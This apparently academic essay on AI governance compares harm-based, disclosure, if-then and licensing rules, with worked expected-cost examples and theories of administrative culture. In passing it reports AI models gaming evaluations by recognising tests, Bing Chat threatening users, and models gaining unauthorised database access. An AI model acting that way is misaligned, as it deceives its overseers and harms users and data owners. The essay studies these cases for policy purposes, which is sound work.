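# Regulatory tolerance for uncertainty and the adoption of trigger-based AI safety rules

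## Trigger-based rules and the other ways to regulate an uncertain AI risk

A trigger-based AI safety rule states in advance an observable condition and the duty that takes effect when that condition is met. For example, a developer might have to tighten security around an AI model if a test shows that the model can help with a cyberattack. Such rules date from 2023 and apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Governments can instead wait to act until a model has hurt people, require developers to publish what they know, or forbid release until an official agrees that the model is safe enough.

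Choosing how to regulate an uncertain AI risk is hard because capabilities arrive faster than evidence about them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave a society exposed. Governments have responded differently. One possible explanation is administrative culture, the lasting habits and legal assumptions that shape how a country's officials and courts handle evidence, discretion and industry.

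### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be able to talk a novice through making a biological weapon. Some tests suggest it can, others do not, and nobody has tried it for real. Several companies faced a similar situation in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, and added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out this ability.

Under a harm-based rule, the government may intervene only after someone has demonstrated harm or a well-evidenced risk of it. The developer has no special obligations at release. The authority carries the burden of proof, so the model stays on the market while nobody knows whether it gives attackers meaningful help. How early the authority can act depends on what counts as "well-evidenced". An agency that counts only injuries must wait for an attack, while one that accepts simulations and expert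 projections may not have to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for accepting the broader range of evidence, noting that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. The comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is, because the physics of nuclear weapons is settled, whereas the report itself calls the science of AI evaluation immature.

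A disclosure duty starts earlier, usually once a developer or a model is large enough to fall within the law, whether or not the model is dangerous. The developer must report truthfully what it tested, what it found and what it plans to do, but it need not prove the model safe. If the tests are inconclusive, it can publish that fact and still release the model. Bommasani and colleagues favour disclosure partly because it produces the evidence that regulators lack, though they concede that transparency does not guarantee accountability or redress. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier AI Auditing* that disclosure is limited in practice because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Disclosure is also awkward in the bioweapon case, because a full account of what the model got right would itself be a hazard.

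An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". The expensive duty begins when a test shows the capability. The wording determines who must prove what and how doubt is treated. Read literally, "if the model has the capability" exempts a model whose test results are ambiguous, which makes the rule close to a harm-based one. If the rule instead requires safeguards "unless the developer can rule the capability out", the same model needs them, and the rule is close to licensing.

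Precautionary licensing forbids an activity until the developer has satisfied an authority that it is safe enough. The developer bears the burden of proof before release, and if nobody knows whether a model is safe enough, it is not released. *Affirmative safety* (2024) describes this burden of proof as normal in high-risk industries with mature risk management. The developer would typically submit a safety case, which *Safety Cases* (2024) defines as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Six British industries use safety cases.

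*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives the main reason for making developers prove that their models are safe. Current tests easily miss things, so regulators cannot treat powerful models as "safe unless proven unsafe", and governments may not acquire the expertise to prove a model unsafe themselves. The paper adds that weak models are easy to prove safe. For strong models, the proof may be impossible for anyone to provide. The skills that make a model dangerous in biology are also likely to come with skills that are useful in medicine, so a strict authority would hold back both.

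### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of trigger-based rules in 2023 and explained it in detail in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His worked example is an AI that could give advice on weapons.

Karnofsky's trigger-based rule begins with a threshold, which he calls a tripwire. An AI crosses it when it can advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and he takes "substantial" to mean something like more than 10 percent. In a follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he looks for threats that warrant a tripwire. These have a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage,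 or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and require safeguards that take a long time to prepare. AI-assisted fraud may not qualify, since banks could respond to early incidents before the losses grew too large.

Then somebody has to test for the capability. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give amateurs the model and basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group. Researchers can substitute a pathogen that is harmless to people and about as hard to work with, but such trials are slow and expensive, and in 2024 most testers just asked models questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails these question tests is probably useless as a weapons adviser, provided the testers tried hard enough to draw out its best performance, but a model that passes may or may not be useful.

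For models that pass, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest evaluations that are practical to run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task of equal difficulty. If a model passes those too, there is no practical way left to settle whether it has the capability, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume there is a strong possibility that it does and act on that assumption.

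Under the safeguards in the example, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The storage condition matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

On paper, the safeguards must exist by the time the capability does. A developer that cannot meet this deadline should neither deploy nor store the model, which in practice means pausing development when warning signs appear. Some policies add a buffer by starting the duty when tests suggest that the capability is near.

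Trigger-based rules are weakest on who does the checking. Under the early voluntary policies, companies ran the tests and interpreted the results themselves, though they promised to involve their boards and commission outside audits. Karnofsky says in his primer that long-run success depends on qualified external auditors and legal backing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate accounts do, and they thought outsiders were right to distrust companies "checking their own homework".

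Karnofsky also concedes that trigger-based rules suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. A careful company may fall behind a careless one, so he allows for an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying when a rival outside the scheme is close to building something more capable. Regulators would need such a clause less, because their rules can bind the rival too, at least within their own borders.

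### From company policies to the Seoul commitments and into law

The idea took shape in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) into effect on 19 September. The policy was loosely based on the American biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. It committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities advanced beyond its safety procedures. Anthropic credited the broader framework to ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR.

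A week later METR published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which presents the conditional form as a policy that people who want a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry can both support, because neither side has to give up its view of when the danger will come. The agreement is more limited than it appears, since both sides must still accept the test. METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It edited this passage after readers worried that METR was suggesting otherwise.

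Karnofsky credits the term "if-then commitments" to the paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in *Science* in May 2024. They asked companies to make such commitments to cover the period until regulation was complete. They asked governments to go further, with policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. The British government was by then promoting a version called "responsible capability scaling".

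On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework must state the developer's thresholds and the safeguards tied to them. The thresholds mark the point at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and in the extreme the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They could define them by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, so a signatory could comply without naming any dangerous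 capability. At the close of the summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

If-then commitments have only partly passed into law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act that includes risk assessment and mitigation for the most advanced models, and to California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks. A law like SB 53 requires a company to disclose its framework, but the company still chooses the "if" and the "then" of its commitments. This is roughly the policy Karnofsky favored in 2024, when he judged it too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments.

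### What a threshold does, and why laws count computation

Thresholds serve at least three different purposes, which public debate often confuses. One is to determine who a rule covers. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) is presumed to pose systemic risk unless shown otherwise. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate risks and report serious incidents, even if the evaluations find nothing alarming.

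A threshold can also start a new duty in response to a test result. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" biological capability can be released once it has security controls and safeguards. Other thresholds stop release. Under Meta's framework from the same period, the company must not release a model rated "High" and must stop developing one rated "Critical". Because "High" has different consequences at the two companies, we can learn little about how strict companies are by counting how many have thresholds.

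Older industries often set a numerical limit on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In principle, they would prefer such risk thresholds for AI. But nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably, so they recommend using rough risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, and keeping computation as a first filter.

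Although the concern is capability, laws count training computation mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas capability can be measured only once there is a model to test. A duty that applies during training cannot wait for that test. Computation is also easy to calculate. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching the European threshold in a week would therefore take about 53,000 such chips, more than a start-up with little money could afford. More computation has generally produced more capable models, so it serves as a rough proxy for capability. Heim and Koessler treat it as no more than that. They would use a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, and base the final choice of safeguards on better evidence.

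Training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because developers now get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. The figures are illustrative, but a gap of that size would move a model from well above the European threshold to well below it. Heim and Koessler also count outside verification among the advantages of using compute, but regulators have mostly not put it into practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves.

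Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply. American labour law, for instance, exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from some record-keeping. Bommasani and colleagues accept such tests where the aim is to shield small firms, but advise against using general measures of company size to judge danger. Small developers can build influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a size test can cover a large firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Adding a revenue threshold to a compute threshold makes a law less expensive to comply with and easier to pass, but no better at identifying models that could help someone make a bioweapon.

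### Regulatory tolerance for uncertainty

Regulatory tolerance for uncertainty is a government's readiness to impose duties while the evidence of harm is still incomplete. It does not mean willingness to leave an unresolved danger alone, though everyday English allows that reading. Risk managers use the similar phrase "risk tolerance" for nearly the reverse, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues define as the level of risk an organisation is willing to accept. A government that refuses to license a model whose safety is in doubt has high regulatory tolerance for uncertainty and low risk tolerance. One that waits for an attack before acting has little regulatory tolerance for uncertainty, whether because its officials are relaxed about the danger or because its courts will not let them act on weaker evidence.

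Harm-based rules require the least of this readiness and precautionary licensing the most. If-then commitments are harder to place because legislators must agree now, without proof, that a certain capability would be dangerous, but the more burdensome duty depends on a later test. This can appeal both to a precautionary government, which wants an early commitment, and to one that distrusts speculation and prefers to wait. Adopting a trigger-based rule is therefore weak evidence of either attitude unless we also know who bears the burden when the test is inconclusive, and whether crossing the threshold leads to paperwork or a halt.

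The evidence has to show which of the four rules each government accepted when faced with the same uncertain AI risk, and whether its administrative culture alone could have predicted that choice. If culture explains the choice, the same habits should be visible in how the country treated earlier uncertain hazards, such as industrial chemicals and genetically modified organisms. Those habits should also predict its AI rules better than simpler facts do, such as whether the leading developers have their headquarters there.

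## When acting on a trigger beats waiting for harm

Before asking whether culture explains a government's choice of rule, it helps to know which rule would minimise expected losses. Elementary decision theory can identify that rule for a given set of numbers, and the result depends heavily on how good the tests are.

### The expected cost of each rule

Suppose that releasing an AI model without extra safeguards leads, with probability p, to a harm that costs society H. Safeguards cost C and, for simplicity, fully prevent the harm. Society expects to lose p × H without safeguards and C with them, so they are worth their price when

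p > C / H.

If the harm would cost $100 billion and the safeguards $1 billion, safeguards that prevent all of the harm are worth having whenever its probability is above 1 percent. They can therefore be justified even when the harm is unlikely. If they prevented only half the harm, the probability would have to be above 2 percent.

Now let p be 2 percent. Always requiring safeguards costs $1 billion per model. Waiting for harm costs nothing at first, but the expected loss is 2 percent of $100 billion, or $2 billion. Requiring safeguards is therefore the better of these two rules, even though the safeguards prevent nothing in 98 cases out of 100.

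A trigger-based rule spends the money only on models that a test flags. The test has a sensitivity, s, which is the share of dangerous models that it flags, and a false-positive rate, f, which is the share of harmless models that it flags by mistake. A "dangerous" model here is one that would in fact lead to the harm if released without safeguards. Leaving aside the price of the test, the expected cost per model is

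C × [s × p + f × (1 − p)] + (1 − s) × p × H.

The first part is the cost of safeguards for every flagged model, and the second is the harm done by dangerous models that pass.

Of 1,000 such models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. A test with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent flags 16 of the dangerous models and 98 of the harmless ones. Safeguards for those 114 models cost $114 billion, and the four dangerous models the test misses do $400 billion of damage. The average cost is about $0.51 billion per model. If the sensitivity is only 40 percent, the test misses 12 dangerous models and the average cost rises to about $1.31 billion per model.

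| Rule | Safeguards ($ billion per model) | Expected harm ($ billion per model) | Total ($ billion per model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always require safeguards | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Wait for harm | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Trigger, 80% sensitivity | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Trigger, 40% sensitivity | 0.11 | 1.20 | 1.31 |

The trigger beats the always-on rule only when the test's sensitivity is above about 55 percent. At 55 percent, a model that passes still has a 1 percent chance of causing the harm, the level at which safeguards become worthwhile. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, a pass lowers the risk from 2 percent to about 0.45 percent, and the developer can reasonably skip the safeguards. With a sensitivity of 40 percent, a pass lowers it only to about 1.3 percent, so the government should want safeguards whatever the result.

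Beating the wait-for-harm rule is much easier. A sensitivity of 5 percent is enough, because at these odds almost any precaution is better than none. Even flagging one model in ten at random would cut the expected cost from $2 billion to $1.9 billion. In this example, a government with a poor test should require safeguards for every model, although people often treat immature testing as a reason to hold off on regulation.

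Nobody can measure the sensitivity directly, because that would require a set of models known to have led to catastrophes. It may be falling. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

A regulator can catch more dangerous models by lowering the score that counts as a positive result, but this also produces more false alarms. Missing a dangerous model costs $99 billion more than safeguarding it, while a false alarm costs $1 billion. A lower threshold that caught 95 percent of dangerous models and flagged 40 percent of harmless ones would still cost about $0.51 billion per model. This favours rules that require safeguards unless the developer can rule the capability out, as long as a false alarm costs money and does not end the project.

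### When nobody agrees on the probability

The 2 percent figure is invented, and real estimates vary enormously. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that experts disagree by orders of magnitude even about when advanced AI will arrive.

Trigger-based rules can accommodate much of this disagreement. With a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the trigger is the cheapest of the three rules for any probability between about 0.13 percent and 4.3 percent, a more than thirtyfold range. That supports METR's hope that people who are worried about AI and people who are not could back the same conditional policy. But someone who puts the danger at 20 percent should reject that policy, because the trigger would then cost $4.24 billion per model, compared with $1 billion for universal safeguards.

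Mengesha and colleagues describe if-then commitments as tripwires that do not require a forecast of when a capability will appear, though they think such commitments only "partially escape this reliance on prediction". Someone must still predict which capabilities to test for. An influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the planners who prepared for it did not anticipate the asymptomatic spread of COVID-19. Likewise, a good test for bioweapons advice may not detect the risk of a different kind of catastrophe.

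### Proving capability instead of harm

Of the 114 models flagged by the better test, 16 would lead to harm, so a flagged model has about a 14 percent chance of leading to harm. That is fourteen times the level at which safeguards pay for themselves, but a "more likely than not" standard of proof requires more than 50 percent. An authority that had to meet this standard for harm could not act on the result and would bear the $2 billion expected cost of waiting. To get past 50 percent with the same sensitivity, the test's false-positive rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent.

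Courts differ in how much proof they demand, but a rule fixed in advance can work under any of their standards because it changes what the authority has to prove. The legislature decides that a model with a certain capability needs safeguards, because it is worth spending $1 billion to remove a 14 percent chance of losing $100 billion. When a model arrives, the authority has to prove only that the model has that capability, for example by showing that amateurs completed a safe task of equal difficulty with its help.

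The authority may be able to prove beyond serious doubt that a model can coach a novice even when harm remains unlikely, because harm also requires someone to want to cause it and succeed. Many of the 98 false alarms could be models that have this capability but are never used by a novice with bad intentions. Their positive results would be correct about capability, even though no harm followed.

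Before any model has the capability, the legislature still has to be persuaded that it is dangerous enough to regulate. Developers can also dispute the trigger itself. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can block action, as it has in climate negotiations. They add that AI developers publish substantially different thresholds and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when one has been crossed. A capability is easier to prove than future harm only if the rule specifies the test and the score that triggers it.

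### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The analysis so far assumes that the government decides only once, but in practice it can wait, learn something and decide again. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines how this affects the first decision when one option is permanent. Its example is land that cannot be restored once a developer builds on it. As *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) explains the result, someone who ignores the chance of learning more about the land's value will always understate the case for preserving it. Preservation leaves both options open, and economists call the extra value of that flexibility quasi-option value.

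Fisher and Hanemann apply the idea to pollution, where failing to act can be the permanent mistake. If another species replaces the trout in a polluted lake, the trout may never return, even after the water improves. A government that controls pollution and then learns that the lake was in no danger can let the pollution resume, but if it waits and loses the trout, it can no longer act on what it learns. The option value of control is how much more future information is worth if the government acts now than if it waits.

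Publishing an AI model's weights is similar, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose the chance of harm is only 0.5 percent, below the 1 percent bar, and a year of research would settle whether the model is dangerous. Publishing now has an expected cost of $0.5 billion, while permanent safeguards cost $1 billion, so a government that ignores the research would allow publication. But if holding the weights back for a year costs $0.1 billion, the government can wait for the research and pay for permanent safeguards only if it finds a danger, at an expected total cost of $0.105 billion. A temporary restriction can therefore make sense at probabilities too low to justify a permanent one.

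The result depends on learning something during the year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. A moratorium with no research programme therefore has little option value.

Regulation can be hard to reverse too. Companies cannot recover money already spent on compliance, and agencies and industries adapt to rules that may turn out to be useless. So in the "evidence dilemma", acting too early and waiting too long can both do lasting damage. Option value would be enough to choose between them if only one could, but the government instead has to judge which mistake would be harder to undo.

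Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find that the prospect of learning does not always favour early action. They compare two economies that consume a good which may later prove toxic, with damage proportional to total consumption over time. The risk is the same in both, but scientists in one will learn more about it before the second period. People in that economy have a reason to "learn then act", since better information will let them cut back only if they need to. They also have a reason to consume less now, because their later consumption will depend on what scientists learn, which exposes them to more risk as seen from today.

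Restraint wins only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly they save when their future income becomes riskier. For a utility function v, the condition is

−v‴ / v″ > 2 × (−v″ / v′).

Under the common utility function with constant relative risk aversion, the prospect of better science is a reason to do more now only if that constant is below one, and a reason to do less if it is above one. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions for doing more now restrictive but plausible, and find them basically the same whether or not the damage is reversible.

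The two lines of work apply to different AI risks. Publishing dangerous model weights is a single step that closes off later choices, like building on the land. Harms that grow with use, such as a gradual dependence on AI advice, look more like the toxic good. For those harms, the expectation of learning more later supports early restriction only under particular assumptions about how people value risk.

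### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that precautions create risks of their own. He criticizes the strong form of the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and demands regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all" because every option, from doing nothing to regulating strictly, carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all. Withholding an AI model because it might help a terrorist, for example, may also prevent it from helping to find a vaccine.

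The expected-cost rule survives this objection if C includes society's losses from the safeguards as well as the developer's costs. If safeguards also slow medical research, at an expected loss of $1.5 billion for each restricted model, requiring them for every model costs $2.5 billion, which is worse than waiting for harm. The trigger with 80 percent sensitivity costs about $0.69 billion, because it restricts only 11 percent of models. Its advantage would shrink if the flagged models were also the most useful ones, which is likely in biology. Even so, Sunstein's objection is much stronger against blanket rules than against triggers.

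Sunstein accepts some forms of precaution. He grants elsewhere that the precautionary principle can be seen as a plea for "regulatory insurance", though he thinks it fails as a general guide because there are risks on all sides. His later *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) supports special precautions against catastrophic worst cases. It also recommends that regulators who do not know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm buy an "option" to prevent it later. A trigger-based rule works much like such an option, because the government pays for testing and planning now and keeps the ability to impose safeguards in time.

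### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers have argued about how much evidence an AI law needs since at least the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. During that debate, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major legislation without such evidence might do more harm than good, and noted that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds then in European and American rules. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

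Their standard may mean that the evidence should be stronger when a rule is more expensive or harder to reverse. That is p > C/H with a larger C, and it is hard to dispute. But if the standard is a fixed level of proof however large the harm might be, it has the same fault as "more likely than not" and would block safeguards that are well worth adopting.

The same article proposes a blueprint that matches possible conditions, including specific model capabilities, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that this closely resembles if-then commitments and argued that such commitments are evidence-based, since no restrictions apply until a test shows the capability. It also warned that if lawmakers start work on the legal framework only when a model crosses a tripwire, and then take two years, the law may come too late. However, a critic who wants evidence of harm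 will not be satisfied by evidence of capability, so the two sides may agree on the form of the rule and still disagree about the trigger.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. For instance, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record.

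They also compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, and object that five of the 2024 article's seventeen signatories had industry affiliations it did not list. The history of those industries is a good reason to ask who gains from delay, but it does not show that the evidence about AI is stronger than Bommasani, Arora and colleagues believed.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these rules produce the missing evidence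 and the burden they impose is mostly paperwork.

The worked example shows how much that evidence could be worth. A government whose test has a sensitivity of 40 percent does best to require safeguards for every model, at $1 billion each. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, it could use the trigger instead, at about $0.51 billion per model. A process rule that raised sensitivity from 40 to 80 percent would therefore be worth up to about $0.49 billion per model, even though it prevents no harm by itself. That saving depends on a later substantive rule that uses the better test. Without one, the government pays for the information and still bears the cost of waiting.

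Casper and colleagues are probably right that registering a model with the government is a very small burden. But an independent risk assessment, another of their process rules, could delay a release and expose trade secrets. Process rules are also less neutral than they sound, because the information they produce may lead to restrictions or lawsuits later. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and answer that a democracy should not be protected from its own access to information. Their answer is persuasive as political philosophy, but it gives companies a good reason to oppose even light reporting duties.

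The two camps have since moved closer. In the California report of 2025, Bommasani (again a lead writer) and colleagues recommend several kinds of "evidence-generating policy". GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma in this way. It also records that since the law passed in 2025, AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Some of the evidence sceptics wanted in 2024 now exists, at least for cyberattacks.

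### From the best rule to the rule a government chooses

Decision theory can be used to choose a rule once the numbers are known. It cannot show which rule a government will choose, partly because governments disagree about the numbers and partly because no government bears all the costs. A country that is home to the developers, pays the full $1 billion for safeguards and would suffer 30 percent of the harm should act only if the probability is above 3.3 percent, so at 2 percent it would wait. A country that has no developers, pays 2 percent of the cost through higher prices for services and would suffer 5 percent of the harm should act at any probability above 0.4 percent. Two governments with the same beliefs and the same attitude to uncertainty could therefore choose opposite rules.

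Casper and colleagues compared what seven jurisdictions had done by February 2025 against 15 process goals, including a public AI institute, model registration, risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The table shows how many goals each jurisdiction had met.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Proposed, in full or in part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
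| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The record only partly fits what one would expect from the division of costs. The EU, which has few leading developers, had done the most, and the United States, which has most of them, had done almost nothing at the national level. But Canada and the United Kingdom had met as few goals as the United States despite having less industry to protect, and China had met more despite having leading developers of its own.

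The counts are also rough, because they weight an institute that evaluates models the same as a legal duty to assess risks. They predate SB 53 and leave out state laws. All 15 goals concern process, so the EU's lead shows that it was more willing than the others to demand information from developers, but not that it would restrict a model after a positive test.

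## Theories of administrative culture and what they predict

Counting process goals shows how much each jurisdiction had done by early 2025, but not whether culture influenced it. Testing a theory of administrative culture requires a falsifiable prediction about what a rule contains. Otherwise, "culture" can explain any outcome after the fact. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and politics, concedes in *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality* that many people regard political culture as what remains when other explanations have failed.

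### Five questions to ask of any AI rule

Predictions are easier to check if every AI rule is described in the same terms. Five questions cover most of the differences between rules.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| When does the duty start? | Before or during training, before release, after release, after harm |
| What triggers it? | Company size, training computation, a tested capability, an official's decision, an incident |
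| Who judges whether the condition holds? | The developer, an outside auditor, an agency, a court |
| Who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive? | The developer or the authority |
| What is the consequence? | Disclosure, safeguards or a stop |

Training computation triggers the systemic-risk duties in the EU's AI Act. The developer calculates the amount and bears the burden of proof. The duties require disclosure and safeguards but no automatic stop. Karnofsky's tripwire for weapons advice is instead triggered by a tested capability and can end in a stop.

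The burden of proof needs its own question because governments can endorse the same principle and still place the burden differently. Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, contrasts two versions of the precautionary principle. The 1990 Bergen ministerial declaration says only that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, like the strong form that Sunstein criticises, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Wiener finds the Bergen version unobjectionable but not very helpful.

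The five answers should not be added into one score. A requirement to register every model takes effect very early, before training, but costs little, whereas a ban imposed after an accident takes effect late but costs a great deal.

### Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede compared national cultures using surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries. His uncertainty avoidance index runs from 0 to 100 and measures how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. The proposed mechanism is that people who find ambiguity threatening want rules that remove it, and their governments provide those rules. A country with a high score should therefore regulate a poorly understood technology sooner and more strictly.

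That prediction does not follow from the mechanism, because there are several ways to remove ambiguity. A ban removes the uncertain hazard. A bright-line trigger, such as the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, leaves the hazard in place but removes doubt about who must comply. An official who dislikes ambiguity might also refuse to act on a disputed test and demand proof of harm. The same trait could therefore produce precautionary licensing, a trigger-based rule or a harm-based rule, and the index score alone is not enough to predict which.

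The theory becomes testable if we choose one version before looking at the laws. The most defensible version is that countries scoring high on uncertainty avoidance should write numerical thresholds and leave little to judgement, however strict or lenient the rule is. It would fail if those countries relied on words like "appropriate" and "reasonable" while low-scoring countries used numbers.

How much people dislike risk is also distinct from how large they perceive a risk to be. Weber and Ancker (2010), in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, reviewed cross-country research and found differences in how people perceive risks, and therefore in how willing they appear to take them, though nobody had studied the subject systematically. If two publics disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, new information could change their policies even if their dislike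 of ambiguity stayed the same.

### How publics come to trust expert knowledge

Jasanoff observes that governments with the same scientific information often regulate differently. She argues that this is because officials must justify their decisions in a way their own public finds credible, and publics differ in what they find credible.

Americans tell pollsters that they have confidence in science, yet they challenge almost every major decision that rests on it, usually in court. In *Citizens At Risk* (2002), Jasanoff suggests that Americans may trust science in policy because they can easily dispute any particular result. Officials who expect a challenge protect themselves with numbers, which look less arbitrary than judgement. They also tend to distrust the word "precaution", which they consider vague and a possible cover for political expediency.

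British policy has historically relied on experienced public servants whose integrity and judgement people considered beyond doubt. Germany relies more on expert bodies whose members represent the relevant range of opinion in society and reach agreement among themselves. Jasanoff argues that both countries largely rely on trust in institutions where the United States relies on calculation.

For AI, the theory predicts what triggers a duty and who decides whether it applies. An American rule should use a measurable trigger and give outsiders enough information to contest the result. Britain should give an expert body wide discretion and publish fewer fixed numbers. Germany should include industry, labour and civil society in the decision, although it is a poor test case because much of its AI law comes from the EU. An American law that left the decision to the private judgement of a few officials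 would count against the theory, as would a British statute full of numerical triggers. Neither result would show much about strictness, since an agency can use a risk estimate to justify either a ban or doing nothing.

The theory does not easily explain change. After the British government mishandled mad cow disease, and with controversy growing over genetically modified food, Britain created at least four new advisory institutions around 2000 to make the science behind policy more open and accountable. If one crisis can change how a public decides whom to trust, recent crises may predict an AI rule better than tradition does. Jasanoff criticises explanations based on political structure for failing to account for changes in that structure, and the anthropological "cultural theory" of Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky for tying people too rigidly to fixed beliefs. Her own approach, which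 studies how societies interpret their experience, allows for change more easily but makes firm predictions harder to derive.

### Lawsuits and official discretion

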